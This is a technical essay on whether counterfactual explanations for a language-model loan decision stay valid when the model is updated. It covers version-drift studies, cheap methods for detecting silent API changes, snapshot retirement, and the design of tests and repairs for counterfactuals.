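Studies that compare successive versions of a model measure whether its answers are correct. Whether a lender should approve a particular application is often debatable, but a counterfactual explanation describes only whether the model would approve it. If the old version approved an application by mistake and the new one corrects the mistake, the benchmark score improves, but an applicant who followed the counterfactual's advice is refused the loan.

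Benchmark questions also differ from counterfactuals in their margins. They range from very easy to nearly impossible for the model, and many have wide margins. Minimal counterfactuals have very small margins, so they should fail more often than ordinary questions after the same update, as they did in the experiments on small classifiers. But counterfactuals that change the input more than necessary, such as the largest possible house in Mayne and colleagues' test, may fail less often than benchmark questions.

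Like local stability, confidence would probably rank minimal counterfactuals less well than it ranks MMLU-Pro questions, because nearly all minimal counterfactuals are hard cases.

Finally, benchmark questions are not paired the way a counterfactual is paired with its factual input x, so none of the benchmark studies can show whether an update changed the decision on x and made the advice unnecessary.

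### Testing the same edits on a different model

No published study appears to have tested counterfactuals made for one released language model on its successor, although Kostrzewa and Zięba ran this kind of test on small networks. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) compares successive GPT models, but each model wrote new counterfactuals. The comparison therefore measures how well the models write counterfactuals, not whether those made for one model still work on the next.

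The closest direct test is in an appendix to *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a paper on generating counterfactuals. *iFlip* used a large language model to edit texts until a BERT classifier changed its prediction, then tested the same edited texts on a RoBERTa classifier. This somewhat resembles an update, because RoBERTa is a later model with a design similar to BERT's. The table gives the share of edits that changed each classifier's prediction when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. It also includes FIZLE, a simpler method that asks the language model for a single edit without consulting the classifier.

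| Text | iFlip edits: BERT | iFlip edits: RoBERTa | FIZLE edits: BERT | FIZLE edits: RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| News topics | 90.0% | 78.2% | 41.6% | 34.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 56.6% | 62.4% | 40.2% | 75.9% |
| Sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 68.0% | 72.6% | 53.4% | 82.1% |

The RoBERTa figures include edits that had failed on BERT, so they are not survival rates, but they still allow some estimates. At least 94% of the film-review edits that worked on BERT also worked on RoBERTa, as did between 76% and 87% of the news-topic edits. For the sentence pairs, the possible range is too wide to be useful. An edit "works" here if it changes the prediction at all, which is easier than changing it to a specified one of four topics.

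The comparison with FIZLE supports the idea of a selection effect. iFlip had kept its edits because they worked on BERT, and in every row, moving from BERT to RoBERTa was less favourable to them than to the FIZLE edits. The same was true when Qwen3-32B wrote the edits. A ceiling effect may explain some of this, since a rate of 99.6% can hardly rise, but the sentence pairs show the same pattern at much lower rates.

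These edits remained fairly effective across versions on film reviews, perhaps because turning a positive review into a negative one changes its meaning, which any competent classifier will detect. A lender's counterfactual might instead raise an applicant's income from 42,000 to 48,000, and competent models can reasonably give different decisions at the new income.

Large language models can also disagree about the same edited texts. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used several models to label texts after edits that were meant to change their true category. For one set of news articles edited by Qwen2.5-32B, about 35% of the edits changed the topic according to RoBERTa's labels, compared with 78% according to Qwen2.5-72B's. Part of the gap comes from poor edits that left the topic ambiguous. The study was about producing training data, so it didn't check whether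 the edits had changed any model's earlier decision.

Only one of these studies, *Robustness Over Time* by Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), tested fixed edits on successive releases, using versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. The researchers used other language models to prepare adversarial examples, which are small changes meant to cause a mistake without altering the meaning. An edit might replace "happy" with "jovial" in a sentence whose sentiment the model has to classify. Newer versions were not consistently better at resisting these edits. Among three versions of GPT-3.5, the middle one, from November 2023, was the most easily misled in classification tasks.

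This is evidence that the effect of a fixed edit can change in either direction from one release to the next. But Liu and colleagues did not select edits for having worked on an earlier version of the same model. They also compared the versions' overall vulnerability, so two versions with the same score could have failed on entirely different edits.

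## Monitoring of live services

A lender that rents its model can't compare the weights of two versions. It sees only the answers to its own requests, sometimes their probabilities, and whatever the provider chooses to publish. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. Their study showed that outsiders can learn a lot from the answers but can also easily misread them.

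### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

One task was to say whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 of these questions fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noted that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, even if neither can do the arithmetic. They then tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's default answer had changed, and that the study gave no evidence that the model had lost ability.

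Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. Accuracy on all 1,000 fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and a model that always answered "composite" would have scored 50%. If the results for the primes were the same as before, the two sets of figures imply these counts:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes called prime, out of 500 | 488 | 12 |
| Composites called prime, out of 500 | 148 | 1 |
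| All numbers called prime, out of 1,000 | 636 | 13 |

The March version therefore classified about 70% of these composites correctly, which it could not have done by always answering "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor's composites were probably harder because they had no small factors.

The counts still fit a change in the model's default answer. Suppose the log-odds of "prime" are normally distributed within the primes and within the composites, with the same spread in both groups. To reduce the share of primes called prime from 97.6% to 2.4%, an update has to lower the log-odds by about four standard deviations. The same shift would leave almost no composites called prime, and the June version called only one composite prime. The model may have been as able as before to tell the two groups apart, even though its answers no longer showed it. The default may not have been the only change, because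 the June version also stopped working through the problem when asked to, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four.

A counterfactual describes only what the model answers, so it can fail whether GPT-4 lost an ability or only changed how it tends to answer. For example, a counterfactual for the March version might be that it called 17,081 composite but would have called 17,077 prime. The March version called 636 numbers prime, and the June version can have called at most 13 of those prime. Of the counterfactuals that changed the original number to one of those 636 and gave "prime" as the new answer, at most 2% could have remained true. Where the new answer was "composite", the June version would nearly always have given the same answer for the edited number, but it would usually have called the original number composite too, so the edit no longer changed the answer.

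A wide margin gives little protection against a shift of this size. In the loan example, a common shift of −3 in log-odds would move the boundary from 47,000 to 59,000. The lender would then reject even an applicant who had reached 54,000 on its advice, with a margin of 1.75, as well as those who had met lower targets.

Chen and colleagues also found changes that affected how software reads an answer. When they asked GPT-4 for a yes or no in square brackets, it followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. The share of its programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs ran correctly. A lender whose software looks for the exact word "approve" could lose approvals in the same way if an updated model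 wrote "Approve", even though the meaning is the same.

Some of the differences went beyond format or defaults. Between the March and June versions, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey, while repeated runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June). On medical licensing exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

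Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate names, so they knew in advance that the model had changed. To discover an unannounced change, someone has to keep querying the same service, which is expensive to do with benchmarks. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduce the test to a single letter. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities that the service returns for the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, for the reasons of batching and hardware described earlier, so the method compares averages from two periods:

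S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

If three tokens have means of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before the update and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.30 after it, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and S is 0.15.

A permutation test then estimates how likely such a value is to arise by chance. It pools the readings from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large. A 5% alarm threshold would be far too loose for continuous use, because hourly tests of an unchanged service would raise about 438 false alarms a year.

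For live services, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 hourly readings with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the recorded tokens typically rose or fell by a factor of 2.7. The rule should make false alarms rare, but its false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody outside the providers knows when the models changed.

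The strict rule also makes the method much less sensitive than it was in the laboratory. There, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models, and the statistic could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. A change that small would probably not raise S above 1.0. Over all the copies, the method's AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions, and the margins of error overlap. The method's clear advantage is its price, since one request an hour costs $0.14 a year at the prices they assumed for GPT-4.1, while running the algebra questions every hour costs $332 a year.

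Researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers for a combined total of about 43 years and found 37 suspected changes. The average rate was 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, but provider rates ranged from zero for OpenAI to 2.2 for Fireworks. If changes occurred independently at the average rate, a service would have about a 35% chance of changing at least once during the six months an applicant might spend trying to raise her income.

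Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. Even with these models, a customer couldn't be sure that the provider was running the published weights unaltered.

The method works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 23% of the services that responded returned them.

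### Prompts on which the model is tied

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the text that a service returns, not log-probabilities. Their method, B3IT, relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero, a service normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input the first token varies. B3IT finds these inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. It found at least one on 73% of 131 commercial services after trying 1,000 prompts on each.

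Exact ties between logits should be almost impossible, and Chauvin and colleagues attribute those that occur to rounding and to variation between runs. Ties help detect updates because a low temperature magnifies small differences. If two logits differ by d, the odds of the first token over the second are e^(d/T), where T is the temperature. A tie gives even odds, but at a temperature of 0.01, an update that raises the first token's logit by 0.05 changes the odds to about 148 to 1, so the second token almost never appears. On a prompt where the logits were already 2 apart, the same shift would have no visible effect.

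In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if any token appears in the old replies but not in the new ones, or the reverse. For k equally likely tokens, n₁ old replies and n₂ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

When a prompt has two equally likely reply tokens and the test compares 50 old replies with three new ones, the false alarm rate is 25%, because the three new replies will all be the same a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 76% of tests.

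For continuous monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculated the total variation between the old and new replies and averaged it over up to five prompts. They reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern, since the average for an unchanged service with two-way ties is only about 0.25. But the rule probably misses some real changes. If two tokens were equally likely and one of them becomes certain, the total variation is exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold.

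B3IT costs more than tracking log-probabilities, but hourly monitoring with five prompts and three replies to each still costs only about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. With this setup, its AUROC on altered open models was 0.9. The best other text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. For the live services in the study, B3IT would cost an average of $0.52 a year.

Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues tested 53 services once a day and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI had publicly announced one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, it began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model at two providers. Together AI had announced a replacement for that model a few days earlier, so these providers may have made a similar switch.

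Providers can make both methods unusable. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, does not return log-probabilities or let customers set the temperature. Customers also can't turn off its reasoning. B3IT needs to see the first token a model generates, which is a further problem when the model reasons before it answers. Chauvin and colleagues couldn't apply B3IT to two services that hid the reasoning.

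### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

A customer can avoid some changes by using a dated model name. OpenAI sells certain versions as dated "snapshots", such as gpt-4-0613 for the GPT-4 of 13 June 2023. Other names are aliases, which point to whichever version the company selects. OpenAI tells customers in its API reference to expect differences between snapshots, and warns that the same messages may work differently with a different GPT-4o snapshot. A lender that uses a dated name therefore chooses when to switch, at least until OpenAI retires the snapshot.

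Users of the alias chat-latest cannot control when the model behind it changes. OpenAI introduced the alias on 28 May 2026 and moved it to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An applicant who received advice from that service in May would have faced three updates in just over four months. OpenAI says it will update the alias regularly and recommends other models for production use.

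A model whose name doesn't contain "latest" can change too. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing either name. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A lender that uses the models to read scanned payslips would have had reason to do so, though one that sends only text might have seen no difference.

Providers eventually retire every snapshot. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Some applicants need more than six months to follow the advice they receive. Some customers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, which would give a lender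 the frozen model that Wachter and colleagues had in mind. When OpenAI retires a model, customers also lose any versions they fine-tuned from it.

Retiring a model also prevents people from running new tests of old claims about it. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the March version in Chen and colleagues' study, on 26 March 2026, and scheduled the June version's shutdown for 23 October 2026. Nobody can now repeat the comparison through OpenAI's public service. The replies that Chen and colleagues published still show how the March version answered their questions, but not how it would have answered an edited question. Similarly, a lender that saved only its decisions and not the counterfactual runs could not show how a retired model would have treated an edited application if an applicant disputed the advice.

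Requests fail when a provider shuts a model down, but if the provider redirects the model's name to a different model, as Together AI did, they continue to work, and a customer who hasn't read the announcement may not notice the change. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that providers should disclose every change to their models or infrastructure so that customers can check whether it affects them. Each provider sets its own terms, so OpenAI's promises don't bind a company that hosts another developer's model.

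### What an alarm does not reveal

An alarm shows that something about the service changed, but not which decisions changed. One of the 37 alarms in the log-probability study came from a service whose tokens had new spellings but the same probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how it converted tokens to text. Neither method can distinguish a new checkpoint from a change in the serving software or the system prompt.

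When B3IT detects a change, the size of the effect on decisions is just as uncertain. In the earlier quantization example, an average shift of 0.01 in the log-odds would change about one loan decision in 4,000. A shift that small could break a tie and trigger B3IT, but so could an update like the one to GPT-4 that reversed most of its answers about primes.

Minimal counterfactuals are nearly border inputs themselves. But the lender can't tell from an alarm on unrelated prompts whether the update moved the counterfactuals towards approval or rejection, so it has to re-test them.

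The advice may also stop holding without triggering an alarm, because a provider may change how it handles only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues report that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a similar fault moved the log-probabilities by 3 on 16% of the monitoring requests, their average would move by only about 0.5. The rule for live services reports a change only when the average moves by more than 1.0, so it would miss this fault even though about one applicant in six could be getting her decision from the faulty system.

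## How to test whether counterfactuals survive a language-model update

A lender can measure how many counterfactuals survive, rather than predict it, by submitting the same ones to both the old and new versions of the model before the provider retires the old one.

The comparison is fair only if nothing changes except the model version. The lender therefore saves the exact text of x and x', the surrounding prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for turning a reply into a decision, and submits every input in a fresh context. A lender that tries five search methods and reports only the one that did best on the new version will overstate survival, because part of that method's lead is probably luck. Kostrzewa and Zięba kept the models they used for tuning separate from those they used for testing.

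The full test has four parts:

| What the lender runs | What it measures |
|---|---|
| x and x' on the old version | Base validity |
| x and x' on the old version again | Run-to-run noise |
| x and x' on the new version | Survival, and whether the applicant still needs the advice |
| Control edits of x on both versions | Whether a harmless edit of similar size has the same effect |

The last three parts should run at the same time, with requests alternating between the two versions, because a provider can change its servers from one day to the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but one output per day can't rule out ordinary variation between runs.

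### An invented example

Suppose 200 rejected applicants ask what would have changed the decision. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals returned | 190 of 200 | 95.0% (coverage) |
| Valid on the old version | 171 of 190 | 90.0% (base validity) |
| Still valid on the new version | 137 of 171 | 80.1% (survival) |
| Requests with advice that lasted | 137 of 200 | 68.5% (end-to-end) |

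The survival rate has a 95% Wilson interval (a standard margin of error for a proportion) of 73.5% to 85.4%. Of the 63 requests that end without working advice, 29 had already failed before the update.

Some of the other 34 might have failed without an update too. When the lender reruns the 171 counterfactuals on the old version, 164 hold. Survival on the new version is 15.8 percentage points lower than in this rerun, so run-to-run noise doesn't explain about 15.8 of the 19.9 points lost.

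The re-run is necessary because of a selection effect. Some of these counterfactuals passed by luck, so as a group they would probably do worse on a second measurement even if nothing had changed. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3 answered 187 of the analysed questions correctly at least 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of them and reliably better on none, which he attributes partly to this effect. (He had left out questions that both versions always got right, which makes the contrast look starker.)

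The lender compares the two results for each counterfactual to put a margin of error on the 15.8 points. Suppose 133 held in both the old version's re-run and the new version, 31 held only in the re-run, 4 held only in the new version, and 3 failed in both. The net loss is 31 − 4 = 27 out of 171, or 15.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 22 points.

Pairing the results narrows the interval only slightly here, because so few counterfactuals failed the re-run. It can help much more when the results vary more, especially if the lender also averages several runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer about half of 164 programming problems correctly. With one run each and no pairing, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing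 with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also distinguishes two sources of noise, repeated runs and the choice of questions. If the lender cares only about the 171 applicants it has already advised, the choice of applicants adds no error, and more runs are enough. To forecast how often counterfactuals will survive for future applicants, the lender also needs more requests.

### How many runs one counterfactual needs

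The lender can't tell from an overall rate which applicants to contact. Suppose one counterfactual won approval in 9 of 10 runs on the old version and 5 of 10 on the new one. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14), so the fall is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 10 runs on each version, approvals would have to fall from 9 to 3 to be significant. With 20 runs on each, a fall from 18 to 10 gives p ≈ 0.014.

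The advice may be bad even if the test result is not significant. The best estimate for this applicant is that the new version would reject her half the time, so the lender should run her case more times. It should also do this before acting on a significant result, because 171 separate tests at the 5% level can produce eight or nine false alarms.

Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means repeated measurements rank the questions identically. That figure depends on the many questions his models answered the same way every time, so counterfactuals near the decision boundary need more runs.

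Setting the temperature to zero reduces the number of runs needed, but one run is still not enough. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often models that grade answers changed their verdicts between repeated trials. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was still 50% at temperature 0.

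GPT-5 doesn't let customers set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran it three times on the same task. GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. An average can stay steady while individual results change, even when the model version is the same.

If the service returns probabilities, the lender can measure the margin and the shift directly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded how token probabilities varied when four open models processed the same prompt alongside different sets of other prompts. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A minimal counterfactual has an approval probability just above 0.5, so the lender should average several readings of that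 probability.

### Control edits

A counterfactual can pass on both versions without showing that income matters. If the model is almost evenly split between two decisions on x, nearly any edit might change its decision. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a tool that makes small changes to text, lists twelve cases in which a harmless edit turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. The edits include doubled spaces, typos and swaps of easily confused words. These cases are selected illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

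Control edits test whether any edit of similar size would have the same effect as the counterfactual. They change x about as much as the counterfactual does but leave the facts alone, and *Compared to What?* (2026) likens them to a placebo. For its main control, the paper measures the share of tokens that the original edit changed, then prompts a language model for a paraphrase that changes a similar share. A simpler control puts a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt. The control should match the size of the original edit because a full paraphrase changes the text far more than replacing 42,000 with 48,000 does. A suitable control for that edit might replace "annual income" with "yearly income".

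Suppose the old version approves 10 of the 171 applications after control edits, and the new version approves 60. Many of the 137 surviving counterfactuals may then have survived for reasons unrelated to income. The new version may approve more applications in general, or it may change its decision after almost any edit. The results for the unedited x help distinguish these explanations, because a version that approves more in general will also approve many of the originals.

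Running x, x' and one control ten times each on both versions takes 10,260 requests for the 171 counterfactuals, not counting the runs that selected them.

### One update is one observation

The 80.1% describes one update, and the lender should state what kind of update it was. An average of the results for a quantized copy and a new generation would describe neither. Useful categories for a language model include serving-software changes, system-prompt changes, compression, fine-tuning, minor releases and new generations.

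The lender should also run both versions on ordinary applications, because a label such as "minor release" doesn't show how much the model changed. Kostrzewa and Zięba recommend reporting both the share of decisions that changed and the average absolute change in probability, because the two measures can rank updates differently. In their benchmark, flipping some training labels changed fewer decisions than redrawing the training records but changed the probabilities more (by 0.045 on average, against 0.039).

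The Wilson interval applies only to this update, because all 171 counterfactuals faced the same new version. Kostrzewa and Zięba had the same problem and calculated their margins of error from the variation between five base networks instead of treating each test of a counterfactual as independent.

For example, suppose the lender has tested five minor releases and found survival rates of 80%, 92%, 61%, 88% and 74%. The average is 79%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 94%. The 95% range for the next single release is wider, from 42% to 100%. Five updates are too few for a precise forecast, no matter how many applicants the lender includes in each.

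### Checking a fragility score

A fragility score is a forecast, so the lender has to record it before seeing the new version's decisions. If the score isn't a probability, as with local stability, the lender can convert it into one by calculating what fraction of counterfactuals with similar scores survived earlier updates.

After the update, the lender groups the counterfactuals by predicted survival and compares the predictions with the results. The table continues the invented example. For the last column, the lender instead sorts the same counterfactuals by the old version's confidence at x' and divides them into groups of the same sizes.

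| Predicted survival | Counterfactuals | Average prediction | Observed survival | Observed survival, sorted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 50 | 68% | 54% | 58% |
| 80% to 93% | 60 | 86% | 83% | 82% |
| Above 93% | 61 | 97% | 98% | 97% |

The score ranks the groups correctly but overestimates survival in the lowest one, where the Wilson interval for observed survival runs from 40% to 67%. It also predicts survival hardly any better than confidence does. The gap between 54% and 58% is two counterfactuals, which could easily be chance, so a score that needs 30 extra queries per counterfactual would not be worth using here.

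Sheng and Lu used a stricter check, which measures how much a signal improves the AUROC when added to confidence, so information that confidence already contains doesn't count. They divided the data into five parts and always tested on a part they hadn't used for fitting. A lender that wants a forecast has to use the old version's confidence as the baseline instead of the new version's.

The lender needs both checks. AUROC measures only ranking, and a score that predicts 99% survival for counterfactuals that survive 60% of the time can still rank them perfectly. With only 34 failures, an AUROC of about 0.80 would have a standard error of roughly 0.04 or 0.05, so a small gain over confidence would be weak evidence of a better score.

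Two other problems can make a score look better than it is. Counterfactuals with small margins often fail even when the lender re-runs the old version, so a score may be predicting noise. The lender can check whether the score also predicts the seven failures in the re-run. A score may also work on one update and not on another, as many of Sheng and Lu's signals did. The best test is therefore to fit the conversion on earlier updates and apply it unchanged to the next one.

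### Repairing counterfactuals that fail

If x' fails, the lender should check the new version's decision on x. If it now approves the original application, the applicant can reapply. Otherwise the lender can honour the old advice or give her new advice.

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tested a method that repairs existing counterfactuals as a classifier changes, instead of generating new ones from scratch. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a model learns from. They used three artificial data streams in which the correct boundary between classes moves gradually. They tested two types of classifier, a logistic regression and a decision tree that adapts to new data. Each classifier trained on 1,000 records and then kept learning from another 2,000.

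RobX generated the original counterfactuals. In the September benchmark of small networks, at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals had survived every kind of change. On the drifting stream, as few as 29% were still valid at the end, probably because the classifier had to learn a new boundary, while the benchmark networks mostly relearned the same one.

The table shows results for the simpler of two repair methods. Distances are from the original input, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. "Growing spheres" and "RobX" refer to new counterfactuals that the methods of those names generated after the last update.

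| Stream and classifier | Valid, unrepaired | Valid, repaired | Distance, repaired | Distance, growing spheres | Distance, RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane, regression | 29% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Rotating Hyperplane, tree | 35% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Sine, regression | 75% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Sine, tree | 71% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| SEA, regression | 100% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
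| SEA, tree | 99% | 100% | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

The losses built up gradually over the stream and varied a lot between repeats, with a standard deviation of 34 points for the tree on Rotating Hyperplane.

The repair method checks each counterfactual after every ten new records. If the current model already approves x, the method retires the counterfactual because it is no longer needed. If x' is invalid, or its probability of approval has fallen below 0.6, the method moves x' a distance of 0.05. The direction is a weighted combination of the direction towards nearby recent records that have the desired outcome and, with half the weight, the direction back towards x. Because the threshold is 0.6, many repairs happen before the counterfactual fails.

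The other method queries the model at random points around x' to estimate which direction raises the probability of approval. It was slightly less reliable on the trees, where 95% to 97% of the counterfactuals were valid at the end of the two harder streams. A tree's output changes in jumps, so a straight-line estimate can point the wrong way.

Repair was faster than some forms of regeneration. With the tree on Rotating Hyperplane, 200 rounds of the simpler repair took 2.4 seconds, while eight rounds of growing spheres took 2.7 seconds and a single round of RobX took 8.4 seconds. Eight rounds of nearest-neighbour search took only 0.05 seconds, and its counterfactuals were all valid and about half as far from the original inputs. But they were less plausible, as only 41% of the recent records around them had the desired outcome, compared with 87% for the repaired ones.

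Kostrzewa and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and expect repair to work best when a model changes smoothly. A language-model release usually changes the model a lot at once, and free text is as hard to change in small steps with this method as with RobX. The method is easier to apply to a number. In the loan example, the approval probability on the new version reaches 0.6 at an income of about 51,100. The rule would also have flagged the original advice of 48,000 before the update, because its approval probability was only 0.56.

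Repair corrects the explanation, but it doesn't compensate the person who followed the old one. An applicant who has reached 48,000 would be told she needs another 3,100, and a further update could change the target again. The experiments measured only the counterfactuals, so they don't show how many corrections an applicant would tolerate.

### Using groups of counterfactuals to describe the change

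A list of failed counterfactuals shows that the decision boundary moved, but a lender may also want to know how it moved. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (Stępka and Stefanowski, 2025) compares typical edits before and after a model changes.

Their method adapts the GLANCE algorithm. It finds a counterfactual for every record, then repeatedly merges the two most similar records or groups, judged by how close they are and how similar the directions of their edits are. Each final group has a centre (its average input) and an action vector (its average edit). After the model changes, the method repeats the process and matches each old group to the new group with the nearest centre. A longer action vector means that members of the group need a larger edit, and a change in its direction means that they need a different kind of edit.

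Stępka and Stefanowski tried this on three synthetic datasets with two features. In one, two groups swapped labels. The old and new models disagreed on about half the records, and all the action vectors reversed. Another dataset combined several changes, and the models' predictions differed by 0.1 on average. The difference was concentrated in one group that had moved, and that group's action vector had turned. Another group had disappeared.

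In the remaining case, one group vanished from the data. The retrained model's predictions were almost identical to the old model's, but the action vectors of the other groups changed moderately. Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the model's logic had shifted in a way that its predictions didn't show. This fits the finding from small networks that counterfactuals can fail while predictions on ordinary records barely change. But their method searches for edits that produce realistic inputs, so the missing records could have changed the recommended edits even if the decision boundary hadn't moved.

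A lender can avoid that ambiguity by running the same search on the same applications for both versions. If the required raise grows by about the same amount in every group, the update probably caused a common shift. If it grows only for applicants with a missed payment, the shift is local. Free text has no obvious action vector, but the lender could sort the edits by type, such as a higher income, a guarantor or an explanation of a missed payment, and compare how often each type survives. This adaptation is untested, and even the original method assumes the data form clear groups.

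### What a published counterfactual should state

A reader can't judge an old counterfactual without knowing what the lender tested. The table shows an invented test record for the advice "reach an income of 52,000."

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The snapshot dated 15 September 2026 |
| Date of the test | 7 October 2026 |
| Settings | Full prompt attached, temperature 0, fresh context, decision read from the first token |
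| Runs | Rejected at 42,000 in 20 of 20 runs, approved at 52,000 in 20 of 20 |
| Score | Approval probability 0.78. At the last minor release, 60 of 61 counterfactuals with similar scores survived |
| Expiry | The next change of version, prompt or settings, or 7 April 2027 if that comes sooner |

Testers should record the model's dated version name, not an alias. They should also record the test date, because the provider may change how it serves that version. If the service doesn't let customers set the temperature, testers should note this and report results from additional runs. They should report the score with the kind of update it covers, because 60 of 61 counterfactuals surviving a minor release is weak evidence that they would survive a change to a new model generation.

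The expiry date limits how long anyone should rely on the counterfactual as advice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests when to test it again. It recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and running them automatically whenever the provider, model version, prompt template or document retrieval system changes. The comparison checks for broken requirements instead of differences in wording, which suits a lender that cares only about the decision.

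When a trigger occurs, the lender runs x and x' again. If the advice still holds, the lender can issue a new record for the new version. If it doesn't, the lender should tell the applicant at once, while she can still change her plans.
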